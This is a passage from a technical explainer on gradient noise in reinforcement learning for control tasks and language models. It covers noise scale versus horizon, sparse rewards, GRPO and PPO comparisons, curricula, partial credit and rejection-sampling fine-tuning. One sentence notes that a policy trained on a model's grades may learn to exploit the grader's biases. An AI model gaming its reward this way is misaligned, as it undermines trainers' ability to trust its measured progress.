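We can turn this into a statement about direction. The cosine between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On average, the part of the batch estimate that lies along *g* has length ‖*g*‖. Dividing by the typical length of the whole estimate gives

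expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + ν/*B*)

Wei and colleagues derive this approximation and show that it is accurate when the estimate's squared length varies little from batch to batch.

| Batch size | Expected cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| ν/100 | 0.10 |
| ν/10 | 0.30 |
| ν | 0.71 |
| 10ν | 0.95 |

For a short step of fixed length, the expected gain in reward is proportional to the cosine. While the batch is much smaller than ν, doubling the cosine takes four times as many episodes.

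The same formula applies to batches of labelled examples. In the digit-recognition experiment by Zhang, Clune and Stanley, the true gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of 39%. Two independent estimates should have a cosine of about 1/(1 + ν/*B*), so the noise scale ν of that supervised task is roughly 80 images. REINFORCE's noise scale can be much larger because it tends to grow with the horizon.

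### A thousand coin flips

Suppose a policy flips *H* fair coins. Each coin has its own adjustable logit, and the reward is 1 if the first coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The score function for each logit is +½ after heads and −½ after tails. The true gradient is ¼ for the first logit and 0 for all the others, so its squared length is 1/16.

With a baseline of ½, the advantage is +½ when the first coin lands heads and −½ when it lands tails. The first logit's update is then +¼ either way, with no noise at all. The update to every other logit also has size ¼, but its sign is random. One estimate has squared length *H*/16, of which 1/16 is signal, so

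ν = *H* − 1

Without the baseline, the algorithm makes no update after tails and a double-sized update after heads, and the noise scale is 2*H* − 1.

With *H* = 1,000, a batch of 100 episodes and the baseline, the expected cosine is 1/√(1 + 9.99), or about 0.30. After averaging, the first logit still moves by 0.25, while each of the other 999 typically moves by 0.025. Together, those 999 movements have a length of about 0.79, three times that of the signal. By contrast, if a teacher labelled the first flip "heads" and left the others unlabelled, the cross-entropy gradient would be the same every time and would change only the first logit, so its noise scale would be 0 for any *H*.

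The noise does no direct harm here, because the other coins don't affect the reward and no two coins share a logit. In a language model, tokens share weights, so a random update to one token's probability can change the probabilities of tokens that do affect the reward. Noise also slows learning when the optimiser fixes the length of each step. At a cosine of 0.30, the first logit moves only 30% as far as it would in a noise-free step of the same length.

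A language model is also nearly certain of many of its tokens. If the other 999 coins landed heads with probability 0.99, their score functions would usually be tiny, the noise scale would fall from 999 to about 40, and the expected cosine would rise to 0.85. Noise therefore depends more on the number of uncertain choices in an episode than on its length in tokens.

### Why papers quote different powers of the horizon

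The linear growth in the coin example is a case of a general result. Wei and colleagues assume that the reward is always between 0 and 1 and that the squared length of the score function at each step averages at most *C*. Given everything that happened before a step, the expected score function at that step is zero, which is the fact that makes baselines safe. Score functions from different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the average squared length of their sum is the sum of their average squared lengths, at most *CH*. Multiplying by a reward no larger than 1 can't increase this, so

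*V* ≤ *CH*

To get from variance to noise scale, we also have to assume that the true gradient's length is at least some positive *m*, however long the episode is. Then ν is at most *CH*/*m*² − 1. For the coins, *C* and *m* are both ¼, so the bound is 4*H* − 1, about twice the actual noise scale without a baseline. If the true gradient shrinks as episodes get longer, the noise scale can grow faster than *H*.

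Many robot tasks pay a reward at every step instead of once at the end. If each step pays at most *r*, the total can reach *Hr*. The variance contains the square of the total, which brings in two more powers of the horizon:

*V* ≤ *C r*² *H*³

In the coin example, the power changes with the reward and the algorithm. In the lower part of this table, every head earns 1, so the total reward is the number of heads.

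| Reward | Multiplier on each score function | Variance for large *H* | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip only | Reward | *H*/8 | 2*H* − 1 |
| First flip only | Reward − ½ | *H*/16 | *H* − 1 |
| Every head | Total reward | *H*³/16 | *H*² + *H* − 1 |
| Every head | Total reward − *H*/2 | *H*²/16 | *H* − 1 |
| Every head | Heads from this flip on, minus their expected number | *H*²/32 | (*H* − 1)/2 |

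When every head counts toward the reward and there is no baseline, the variance grows as *H*³. The true gradient grows too, because every flip now affects the reward, so the noise scale grows only as *H*². With a baseline, it grows only as *H*. The last row also excludes the heads that came before a flip, since the flip can't have affected them, and this halves the noise.

*Ranking Policy Gradient* (Lin and Zhou, 2019) bounds the variance of each component of the gradient by a multiple of *H*² times the square of the largest possible total reward, assuming only that each step's score function has a maximum size. This bound allows for all *H* score functions pointing the same way, although on average they partly cancel. If the largest total reward grows in proportion to *H*, the bound grows as *H*⁴. The paper's bound for supervised training on near-optimal episodes doesn't depend on *H*, but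 this training requires finding those episodes first.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards with random errors that average zero. These errors leave REINFORCE's gradient estimate correct on average but add variance of at most a constant multiple of *H*/(1 − γ)². Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead count for little. If a designer sets γ so that 1/(1 − γ) is close to *H*, the limit on the added variance again grows as the third power of *H*.

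All of these are upper limits, so they rule out faster growth, but finding out how fast the noise actually grows requires measuring it.

### Varying only the horizon

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) varied the horizon without changing the task. At each step, their learner saw a handwritten digit and immediately received a reward of 1 if it named the digit correctly. Its answer didn't affect the next digit, so it didn't need to look ahead. They made the algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers as well, with a weight that faded over a horizon *h*. At *h* = 1, only the answer that earned the reward received credit.

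For this setting they derived an approximate formula for the gradient's variance:

*a* + *b*(*h* + 1/*h* − 2)

The first term is the noise inherent in the task, and the second comes from crediting answers with rewards they did not affect. The second term is zero at *h* = 1 and soon becomes nearly linear in *h*. A proportionally larger batch exactly cancels an increase in variance, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy should also become nearly linear in *h*.

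Hilton and colleagues tested horizons *h* from 1 to 256 on networks of several sizes. The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line in *h*, though the fit was worse for larger networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of samples fell as *h* rose, which they suspected was due to poorly chosen settings.

This is good evidence about credit assignment, but the experiment left out other difficulties of long tasks. In most tasks, an action changes what happens next, and the learner may have to explore before it earns any reward. Hilton and colleagues also speculated that the horizon that matters is the delay between the actions an agent is currently learning and their rewards, which may be much shorter than the episode. They estimated that a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version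 of the video game Dota 2 as on the digit task with *h* = 1, and suggested that a longer horizon might explain part of the difference.

### Poor estimates that still improve the policy

In 2018, researchers commonly trained simulated robots on about 2,000 steps of experience per update. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested how accurate the resulting gradients were. They froze policies at several points in PPO and TRPO training, estimated the true gradient from ten million steps, and measured its cosine similarity to estimates from smaller samples.

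At 2,000 steps the agreement was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. It got worse as training went on and was worst on Humanoid, the hardest robot tested. Yet the policies kept improving, and Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they couldn't fully explain why.

Steps from the same episode share much of their reward, so 2,000 steps are not 2,000 independent samples, which partly explains the first puzzle. The number of complete episodes matters more. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this number is far smaller than the number of steps and falls during training. A Humanoid episode ends when the robot falls over, so a robot that has learned to stay upright produces fewer episodes from the same number of steps.

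Small steps can average out noise over time, which helps with the second puzzle. Suppose each update has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, and the true gradient keeps the same direction over 100 equal steps. The policy then moves 10 step lengths along the gradient. The sideways movements point in different directions and add up to only about 10 step lengths, so the total movement has a cosine of about 0.71, the same as a single step from a batch 100 times as large. This averaging works only if the steps don't change the policy so much that the true gradient turns, and it can't explain progress in stretches where the average cosine is zero.

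On the Walker2d robot, the critic's predictions were off by about 50%, and at 2,000 steps it reduced the noise only slightly. Yet policies trained without any baseline earned just over a tenth of the reward of those trained with the critic. Ilyas and colleagues also fitted an accurate critic to five million steps from the current policy, and it reduced the noise much more.

### Measured noise at three horizons

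Wei and colleagues measured both the noise and its effect on training. They used two simulated control tasks with a fixed number of actions. In Pendulum, a single motor has to swing a pole upright, and in HalfCheetah, six controls make a two-legged robot run. The learner received one score between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode. Every batch produced one step of fixed length, so progress depended directly on the cosine.

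The critic-free method, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, was compared with versions of PPO that relied on the critic to different degrees. At the start of a long episode, the final score has almost no direct weight in the version that relied heavily on the critic, and about half the weight in the version that relied on it lightly. The last two columns show the batch size from which GRPO matched or beat PPO at every size tested.

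| Task | Horizon | GRPO noise scale | Caught up with heavy-reliance PPO | Caught up with light-reliance PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | 447 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 533 | 65,536 | 65,536 (tie) |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 144 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1,949 | 4,096 | Not by 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 4,032 | 256 (tie) | Not by 65,536 |

When the horizon grew 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose 41-fold in Pendulum and 28-fold in HalfCheetah. Most of the increase came between 5 and 25 actions. From 25 to 200 actions, the noise scale only doubled in HalfCheetah and barely rose in Pendulum, so the growth wasn't linear. One possible reason for the slowdown is that the norm of the true gradient also grew, especially in Pendulum. The Pendulum policies also came from runs with different batch sizes, so the measurements show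 that noise increases with the horizon but don't establish which power of the horizon it follows.

For the untrained Pendulum policy at 5 actions, subtracting GRPO's group average as a baseline cut the noise scale from about 70,000 with the raw reward to 10.

To test the cosine formula, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes for each policy. They measured noise scales using batches of 65,536 episodes and predicted the cosines at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. For HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the formula gives GRPO an expected cosine of 0.06 with 16 episodes, 0.45 with 1,024 and 0.97 with 65,536.

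Using a critic usually lowers the noise scale but adds some bias. If *c* is the cosine between the average update and the true gradient, the expected cosine for a batch of *B* episodes with noise scale ν is *c*/√(1 + ν/*B*), which no batch size can raise above *c*. Suppose PPO has *c* = 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has *c* = 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. PPO's expected cosine is higher with 1,000 episodes (0.57 versus 0.45), but GRPO's is higher with 10,000 (0.85 versus 0.76). The two are equal at about 4,300 episodes, or about 8,700 if both noise scales double.

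This explains why GRPO usually needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks. The exception is HalfCheetah at 200 actions, where GRPO matched heavy-reliance PPO with batches of only 256 episodes. With heavy reliance on the critic, the gradient's direction became less accurate as training went on, which may have cancelled the benefit of lower noise.

### Longer episodes in language models

The language-model runs from the same study fit this pattern. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on terminal tasks than on mathematics problems. Terminal episodes could contain up to 65,536 tokens, while responses to mathematics problems were limited to 4,096. On terminal tasks, GRPO caught up at a batch size of 2,048 episodes, which can contain up to 134 million tokens, and the learner receives 2,048 scores for them.

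The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the tasks, starting models and training procedures also differed. Wei and colleagues reported noise scales only for the control tasks. They tried three batch sizes on terminal tasks, each four times the last, so the catch-up point could be well below 2,048.

The critic in these runs had seen reference answers or grading tests, so its benefit might have depended on that extra information. To check this in mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained a critic that saw only what the policy saw. Its predictions were less accurate, but across batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, the policy's accuracy on held-out problems changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. The critic's benefit in mathematics therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the extra information. Wei and colleagues did not run this check on terminal tasks.

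Reducing noise with larger batches also takes a lot of compute when episodes are long. On terminal tasks, generating the episodes took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time, which excludes the computers that ran the agents' commands.

### When exact derivatives are noisier

In long episodes, a method without the slope of the reward can outperform one that has it, even when the slope is exact, although Recht argued that a method without the slope can't compete.

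If a physics simulator is differentiable, backpropagation can run from the reward through every simulation step to the policy. At each step, the chain rule multiplies by a matrix that describes how a small change in the current state affects the next one. If every step enlarges a small change by 10%, then 200 steps enlarge it about 190 million times. Systems in which small changes grow like this are called chaotic, and a simulated robot whose feet keep hitting the ground can be chaotic.

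In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) fixed all the randomness in a simulation of Ant, a four-legged robot, and plotted the loss as they changed the policy's weights along a line. The curve was smooth over a few simulation steps but extremely jagged over more, and the variance of the exact gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps. When they averaged over the policy's random actions, the curve became smooth again. The averaged loss therefore had a sensible slope, but the individual gradients were too large and varied for a sample of them to estimate it well.

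They also give a one-dimensional example, a shallow bowl with ripples:

*l*(*x*) = 0.1 sin(*wx*/π) + (*x*/10)² + 0.1

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to *x* smooths out fast ripples and leaves the bowl, whose slope never exceeds 0.2 between −10 and 10. But at *w* = 1,000, the slope of a single ripple reaches about 32, so an estimator that averages exact slopes has to cancel large positive and negative values. A score-function estimator uses only the heights, which the ripples change by at most 0.1. Metz and colleagues found that averaging exact slopes gave a less noisy estimate when the ripples were slow, while the score-function estimator was less noisy when they were fast.

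The proof that *V* ≤ *CH* doesn't assume a smooth environment. As long as the rewards and the policy's score functions stay within their limits, chaos can't make REINFORCE's variance grow faster than linearly with the horizon.

*PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) had reported the same problem with an algorithm that learns a model of a system and improves its policy on simulated episodes. Differentiating through these episodes produced huge gradients with practically random directions, and even millions of episodes would not have been enough for a good estimate. The paper's score-function estimators were accurate with a few hundred episodes.

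Those estimators differed from plain REINFORCE in that the policy was deterministic, the randomness came from the learned model's predictions of the next state, and the score function included the model's derivatives. Parmas and colleagues therefore used some derivatives but avoided multiplying them together over the whole episode. They also devised a method that combines both kinds of estimate at each step, giving more weight to the less noisy one.

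Exact derivatives remain the better choice when the system is stable or the episode is short.

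## What happens when success is rare

In the coin-flip example, half of all episodes earned the reward, and the noise came from flips that had no effect on it. When success is rare, the true gradient is very small and almost every sampled episode produces no update, even if every action matters. This problem usually occurs together with noise from irrelevant actions, but fixing one doesn't fix the other.

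### A combination lock

Suppose a policy has to open a lock whose code is *T* binary digits. It chooses each digit independently, using a separate logit for each. The reward is 1 for the full code and 0 for anything else. If the policy gets each digit right with probability *q*, the pass rate is *p* = *q*^*T*.

After a success, REINFORCE without a baseline moves every logit towards the correct digit by 1 − *q* times the learning rate. After a failure it does nothing. The average update is therefore *p* times the update after a success, and the noise scale is the same as in the two-action example:

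ν = 1/*p* − 1

| Digits | Chance of getting each digit right | Pass rate | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 7.2 |

The policy doesn't wander at random despite a noise scale of 1,023, because every nonzero estimate points exactly along the true gradient. Each of these estimates is also identical to the cross-entropy gradient from one labelled example, since training on the correct code would move every logit by the same 1 − *q*. But the learner gets no information until it succeeds, and a batch of 100 attempts at the ten-digit lock has a 91% chance of containing no success.

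Subtracting the pass rate from the reward as a baseline hardly helps. Each failure then moves the policy very slightly away from the code it tried, and the noise scale falls only from 1,023 to 1,022. There is little to learn from a failure because it rules out only one code in 1,024.

The first success makes the next one much more likely. If it moves each logit by 1, the chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and the pass rate rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 23.

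### A small gradient and empty samples

We can separate the two failures by removing one at a time. An algorithm that computed the exact gradient of the pass rate would have no sampling noise. But that gradient is *p* times the supervised one, so at the start it is 1,024 times shorter. With small steps and the same learning rate, raising each digit's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 56 times as long as with labels. The pass rate would be below 0.6% for about 70% of that time, and most of its rise would come at the end.

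Suppose instead that opening the lock earns a reward of 1,024. At the start, the average update is then as large as the supervised one. But the larger reward multiplies the signal and the noise equally, so the noise scale is still 1,023, and 1,023 out of 1,024 attempts still produce no update.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result about small gradients. For a single input, such as one mathematics problem, let *s* be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible responses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

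length of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × *L* × γ × *s*^(2/3)

*L* is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how much a small change in the model's weights can change its logits. If *s* goes to zero while *L* and γ stay fixed, the gradient also goes to zero.

Only differences in reward can move the policy on average, which is also why baselines are safe. The model's own probabilities weight those differences, so an excellent response that the model almost never produces has almost no effect on the average update.

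The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a model whose responses all earn 0.2 has zero gradient, however much it could improve. When responses are marked right or wrong, *s* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the pass rate, so *s* is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1. The supervised gradient, by contrast, doesn't have to vanish unless the loss is close to its minimum.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the gradient's length, and the limit is sometimes very loose. For the ten-digit lock with even odds on each digit, the limit is about 6, while the actual length is about 0.0015.

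Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for PPO. They also explain that Adam doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes very little compared with the others.

### Testing the theorem

Razin and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets to find out how common such inputs are. Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose reward was low and hardly varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between an input's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews with few such inputs, both correlations were 0.72.

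These correlations could reflect poor sampling, so Razin and colleagues next ran experiments without sampling. They used classification tasks with only a few possible labels, where a program can compute the expected gradient exactly by checking the reward for every label. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example. They then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among those the network had learned. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum on all of them.

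In a simplified linear model, training time provably grows at least as fast as 1/*s*² with reinforcement learning but only as ln(1/*s*) with supervised training, where *s* is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial model. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a pass rate of one in a million gives an *s* of about 0.001. Ignoring constants, training time is then at least 1,000,000 with reinforcement learning and about 7 with supervised training.

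The table shows the best result from each group of settings used to try to rescue training on NarrativeQA. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random, and an entropy bonus rewards it for keeping them varied.

| Method | Average reward on training inputs |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| Higher temperature | 0.077 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.080 |
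| Supervised warm start, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

After a warm start with labels for 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised stage. It also added at least five times as much reward after a warm start as without one, so the labels made reinforcement learning more effective as well as raising reward directly. The models are tiny by current standards, and Razin and colleagues left tests on larger ones to future work.

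### When a group of responses is uninformative

Group methods such as GRPO make no update when every response in a group earns the same mark. For *G* independent responses, the chance that all are correct is *p*^*G* and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − *p*)^*G*. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Pass rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses | 256 responses |
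|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |

Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves the formula unchanged, so a problem the model nearly always solves produces as few mixed groups as one it nearly always fails. If all 16 responses are correct, their average reward is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The lost update matters less here because the model has little left to learn from the problem, but generating the responses takes just as much compute.

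Groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses also differ in how strongly they update the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, when responses are marked only right or wrong, a GRPO update on one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's marks times the difference between the average score functions of the correct and incorrect responses. With 16 responses, the standard deviation is 0.5 if 8 are correct and 0.24 if only 1 is.

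Most groups can be uninformative early in a run. In a sparse-reward experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups contained only failures at the start, and this share fell as the policy improved. Such groups may still affect training if the algorithm penalises the policy for moving away from the version that produced the responses. When the policy is updated several times on one batch, this penalty pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour on those prompts.

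A mixed group, with both correct and incorrect responses, can still leave out a rare kind of success. Suppose half of a model's responses to a problem are correct, but only 1% of all responses use a particular correct method. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a group is mixed but doesn't include that method. The chance is 49% with 2 responses, 92% with 8, 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. The paper shows that updates from such groups can raise the pass rate while making the absent method less likely.

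### Remedies that redistribute samples

The table compares the main remedies by the noise scale of a single attempt at the ten-digit lock with each one applied.

| Remedy | Applied to the lock | Noise scale | New information about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,023 | – |
| Larger groups | Make more attempts per update | 1,023 | None |
| Difficulty filtering | Practise on other locks | 1,023 | None |
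| Warm start | Reveal the code once and move each logit by 1 | 22 | A correct response |
| Easier problems | Use a shorter lock to bring the first five digits to 90% | 53 | Marks on a lock the policy can sometimes open |
| Partial credit | Reward the share of digits that are right | 9 | Grades for failures |

The percentages in the previous table make larger groups look more helpful than they are. At a pass rate of 0.001, going from 16 responses to 160 raises the chance of a mixed group from 1.6% to 15%. But ten groups of 16 use the same number of responses as one group of 160 and contain the same number of successes on average. If the algorithm subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, the total advantage of the correct responses averages (*G* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*) per group. That is 150*p*(1 − *p*) for the ten small groups and 159*p*(1 − *p*) for the large one,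 a gain of only 6%.

Difficulty filtering directs training towards problems that are likely to give mixed groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes uninformative groups after sampling them. This keeps them out of the batch, but generating them still takes compute. At a pass rate of 0.001, it takes about 63 groups of 16, or 1,000 responses, to find one mixed group.

Newer methods try to choose better problems in advance. *LEEPS* (2026) selects problems before generating any responses, balancing those likely to give mixed groups against those whose usefulness is still uncertain. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that the current pass rate is a poor guide to how the chance of a mixed group will change, and uses a probe to predict which problems will give mixed groups later. It changes which problems GRPO trains on but not the update itself, so an all-wrong group remains uninformative. Filtering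 can save a lot of computation, but the skipped problems don't become easier unless the policy learns something relevant from the others.

### Warm starts and easier problems

A warm start supplies correct responses that the policy would otherwise have to find by chance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for an exact match. Models that had first seen the quotation in supervised training learned quickly. Without that training, Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation, made little progress for 40 steps before improving, and Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned. These results don't establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%, because the two models differ in size and the outcome also depends on how many responses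 the trainer samples. At 0.5%, a thousand attempts would contain about five successes.

Training on easier problems can help even without worked solutions. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find paths through star-shaped graphs. Each graph had ten branches of ten nodes leading out from a centre, and the model had to write out the branch that ended at a given node. Writing out a branch chosen at random would be correct a tenth of the time, but before this training the model never produced a correct path.

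Several methods designed for sparse rewards failed, as did ordinary training. One, VinePPO, restarts the policy from points within a response and credits each step with the resulting change in success rate. If every restart fails, every success rate is zero and no step gets credit. Another method was meant to encourage at least one success among several attempts, but it either made the model repeat characters or left its success rate at zero.

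The model learned to solve the task, with no change to the algorithm, when it was trained on an equal mixture of these graphs and smaller ones with five branches of five nodes. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the larger ones, so most of what it learned carried over.

The choice of easier problems mattered. When the smaller graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit worked on the large graphs, but training on a mix of all the types did. A mix is useful because a trainer may not know in advance which problems teach the right skill. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one model and one kind of puzzle.

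Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, also found that difficulty alone is a poor guide to which practice problems help, because the problems must also share skills with the target. Their model wrote programs in an invented language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target puzzles required finding a given sequence of colours. A model that first practised on other pattern-matching puzzles mastered the target puzzles almost completely, but one that practised on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers didn't.

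### Partial credit

Partial credit gives the lowest noise scale in the lock table. If the reward is the fraction of correct digits, almost every attempt provides some information. With the average reward as baseline, the noise scale for *T* digits is *T* − 1, which is 9 for ten digits and 19 for twenty. With the all-or-nothing reward, the noise scale for twenty digits is over a million.

But the lock is an ideal case because every extra correct digit is a step towards the full code. A program that passes most of its tests may use an approach that can never pass them all. Sun and colleagues tested partial credit on the colour-sequence puzzles, where a 4-billion-parameter model had failed all 128 attempts at every test problem. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, training made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised that share for about 100 training steps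 before it levelled off, but complete solutions remained extremely rare.

Partial credit was useful preparation for the all-or-nothing reward. When Sun and colleagues switched the model trained on partial credit back to that reward, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test for about 450 steps, and then the rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. With 768 responses per step, those 450 steps involved about 346,000 responses, so even a pass rate of one in ten thousand would have produced about 35 successes. The long plateau and sudden rise resemble the lock, where each success makes the next more likely. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a simplified model shows the same pattern when training moves from shorter tasks to much longer ones.

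The recipe didn't work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

Another form of partial credit grades each step of a response. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this on the large graphs. They had a stronger model continue from each step, and credited the step with the change in that model's success rate. The stronger models could solve 65% or 85% of the graphs, and 50% to 60% of steps received a non-zero advantage. The policy still never solved the task, and its responses often became repetitive. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the policy for their success rates to indicate which steps would help it. A non-zero update is therefore not enough unless it favours steps the policy can use.

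A further risk of training a policy directly on a language model's grades is that the policy may learn to exploit the grader's biases instead of reasoning better (*VeriGate*, 2026). When grades help, the benefit varies. In *FLARE* (2026), adding a model's grades to a pass-or-fail reward improved coding agents on all four benchmarks, by 2.8 percentage points on one of them, using the same number of responses. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report that graded rewards made training about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on robot tasks but only 1.1 times on mathematics problems.

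A reference answer can also provide a graded reward. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let a model write out its reasoning, then rewarded it according to the probability it gave to the reference answer. If a line of reasoning raises that probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the increase is less than 0.0001, but the logarithm rises by 4.6. For the lock, the gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*. Dividing by *p* cancels the factor that made the gradient of *p* small and leaves the supervised gradient.

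On mathematics problems with short answers, log-probability rewards achieved success rates equal to or higher than those of right-or-wrong rewards. On long answers, where an exact match is extremely unlikely, right-or-wrong and plain probability rewards both failed, while log-probability rewards did about as well as supervised fine-tuning. But the model's written reasoning became very short and stayed short, so the training had largely turned into supervised fine-tuning.

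## Guess-and-check compared with supervised learning

Log-probability rewards recover the supervised gradient but require a reference answer. With only a checker, a trainer can get the same gradient on average by sampling responses until one passes, then training on that response as if it were a label.

### Sampling until something passes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is guess-and-check used as a training method. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe it as a loop of three steps:

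1. Sample several responses to each problem from the current model.
2. Check them and discard the ones that fail.
3. Change the weights to raise the log-probability of the rest, as in supervised fine-tuning.

A search without learning, like Codex's hundred attempts at each programming problem, stops after the second step and leaves the model unchanged.

STaR, an earlier variant of the method, samples one response per problem and restarts from the original model in every round. For difficult problems, it puts the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only has to supply the reasoning. *BRiTE* (2025) connects these variants with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the trainer can recognise a correct answer, but the reasoning that leads to it is hidden, and the sampled responses fill it in.

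To find the average update, suppose the trainer samples until one response passes. The pass rate *p* is the sum of π(*y*) over all correct responses *y*, so the response that survives is *y* with probability π(*y*)/*p*. Its average score function, summing over correct responses only, is

Σ (π(*y*)/*p*) ∇log π(*y*) = (1/*p*) Σ ∇π(*y*) = ∇*p*/*p* = ∇log *p*

The first and last steps use the rule for differentiating a logarithm. Davis and Recht use this calculation to show that sampling until success gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log *p*.

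In the "7 × 8" example, only the response 56 passes, so it is the only one trained on, and the update to the logits is always −0.5 for 54, +0.7 for 56 and −0.2 for 63. The labelled example produced the same update without any sampling, while guess-and-check needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3, samples on average. At a pass rate of 0.01 it needs 100. Davis and Recht point out that one could train an ordinary classifier this way, by sampling labels until the right one came up, though they admit this would not be very practical.

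Most reasoning problems have many correct responses, because any text that ends in the right answer passes. The update therefore depends on which correct responses the model happens to sample. It is still an average of ∇log *p* over those responses, but it no longer matches the gradient from a particular written solution.

### Dividing by attempts or by successes

Sampling until success can take a very long time on a hard problem, so trainers usually fix the number of responses at *N*. If *K* of them are correct, the trainer adds up the score functions of those *K* responses and then has to choose what to divide the sum by.

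Dividing by *N* gives REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, which performs gradient ascent on *p*. Dividing by *K* gives the average over the successes, which approximately performs gradient ascent on log *p*. On a single problem, both updates point in the same direction, but dividing by *K* makes the update 16 times as long if 1 of 16 responses is correct, and twice as long if 8 are.

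REINFORCE without a baseline is therefore a form of guess-and-check. Some versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning also weight problems the way REINFORCE does. Xiong and colleagues' formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the responses kept, so a problem with three correct responses counts three times as much as a problem with one.

Davis and Recht extended this comparison to other algorithms and showed that each one does gradient ascent on an increasing function of the pass rate when answers are marked right or wrong. The slope of that function at a problem's pass rate is the weight the algorithm gives to ∇*p* for that problem.

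| Method | Function it climbs | Weight on ∇*p* | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling until success | log *p* | 1/*p* | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO with large groups | 2 arcsin √*p* | 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |

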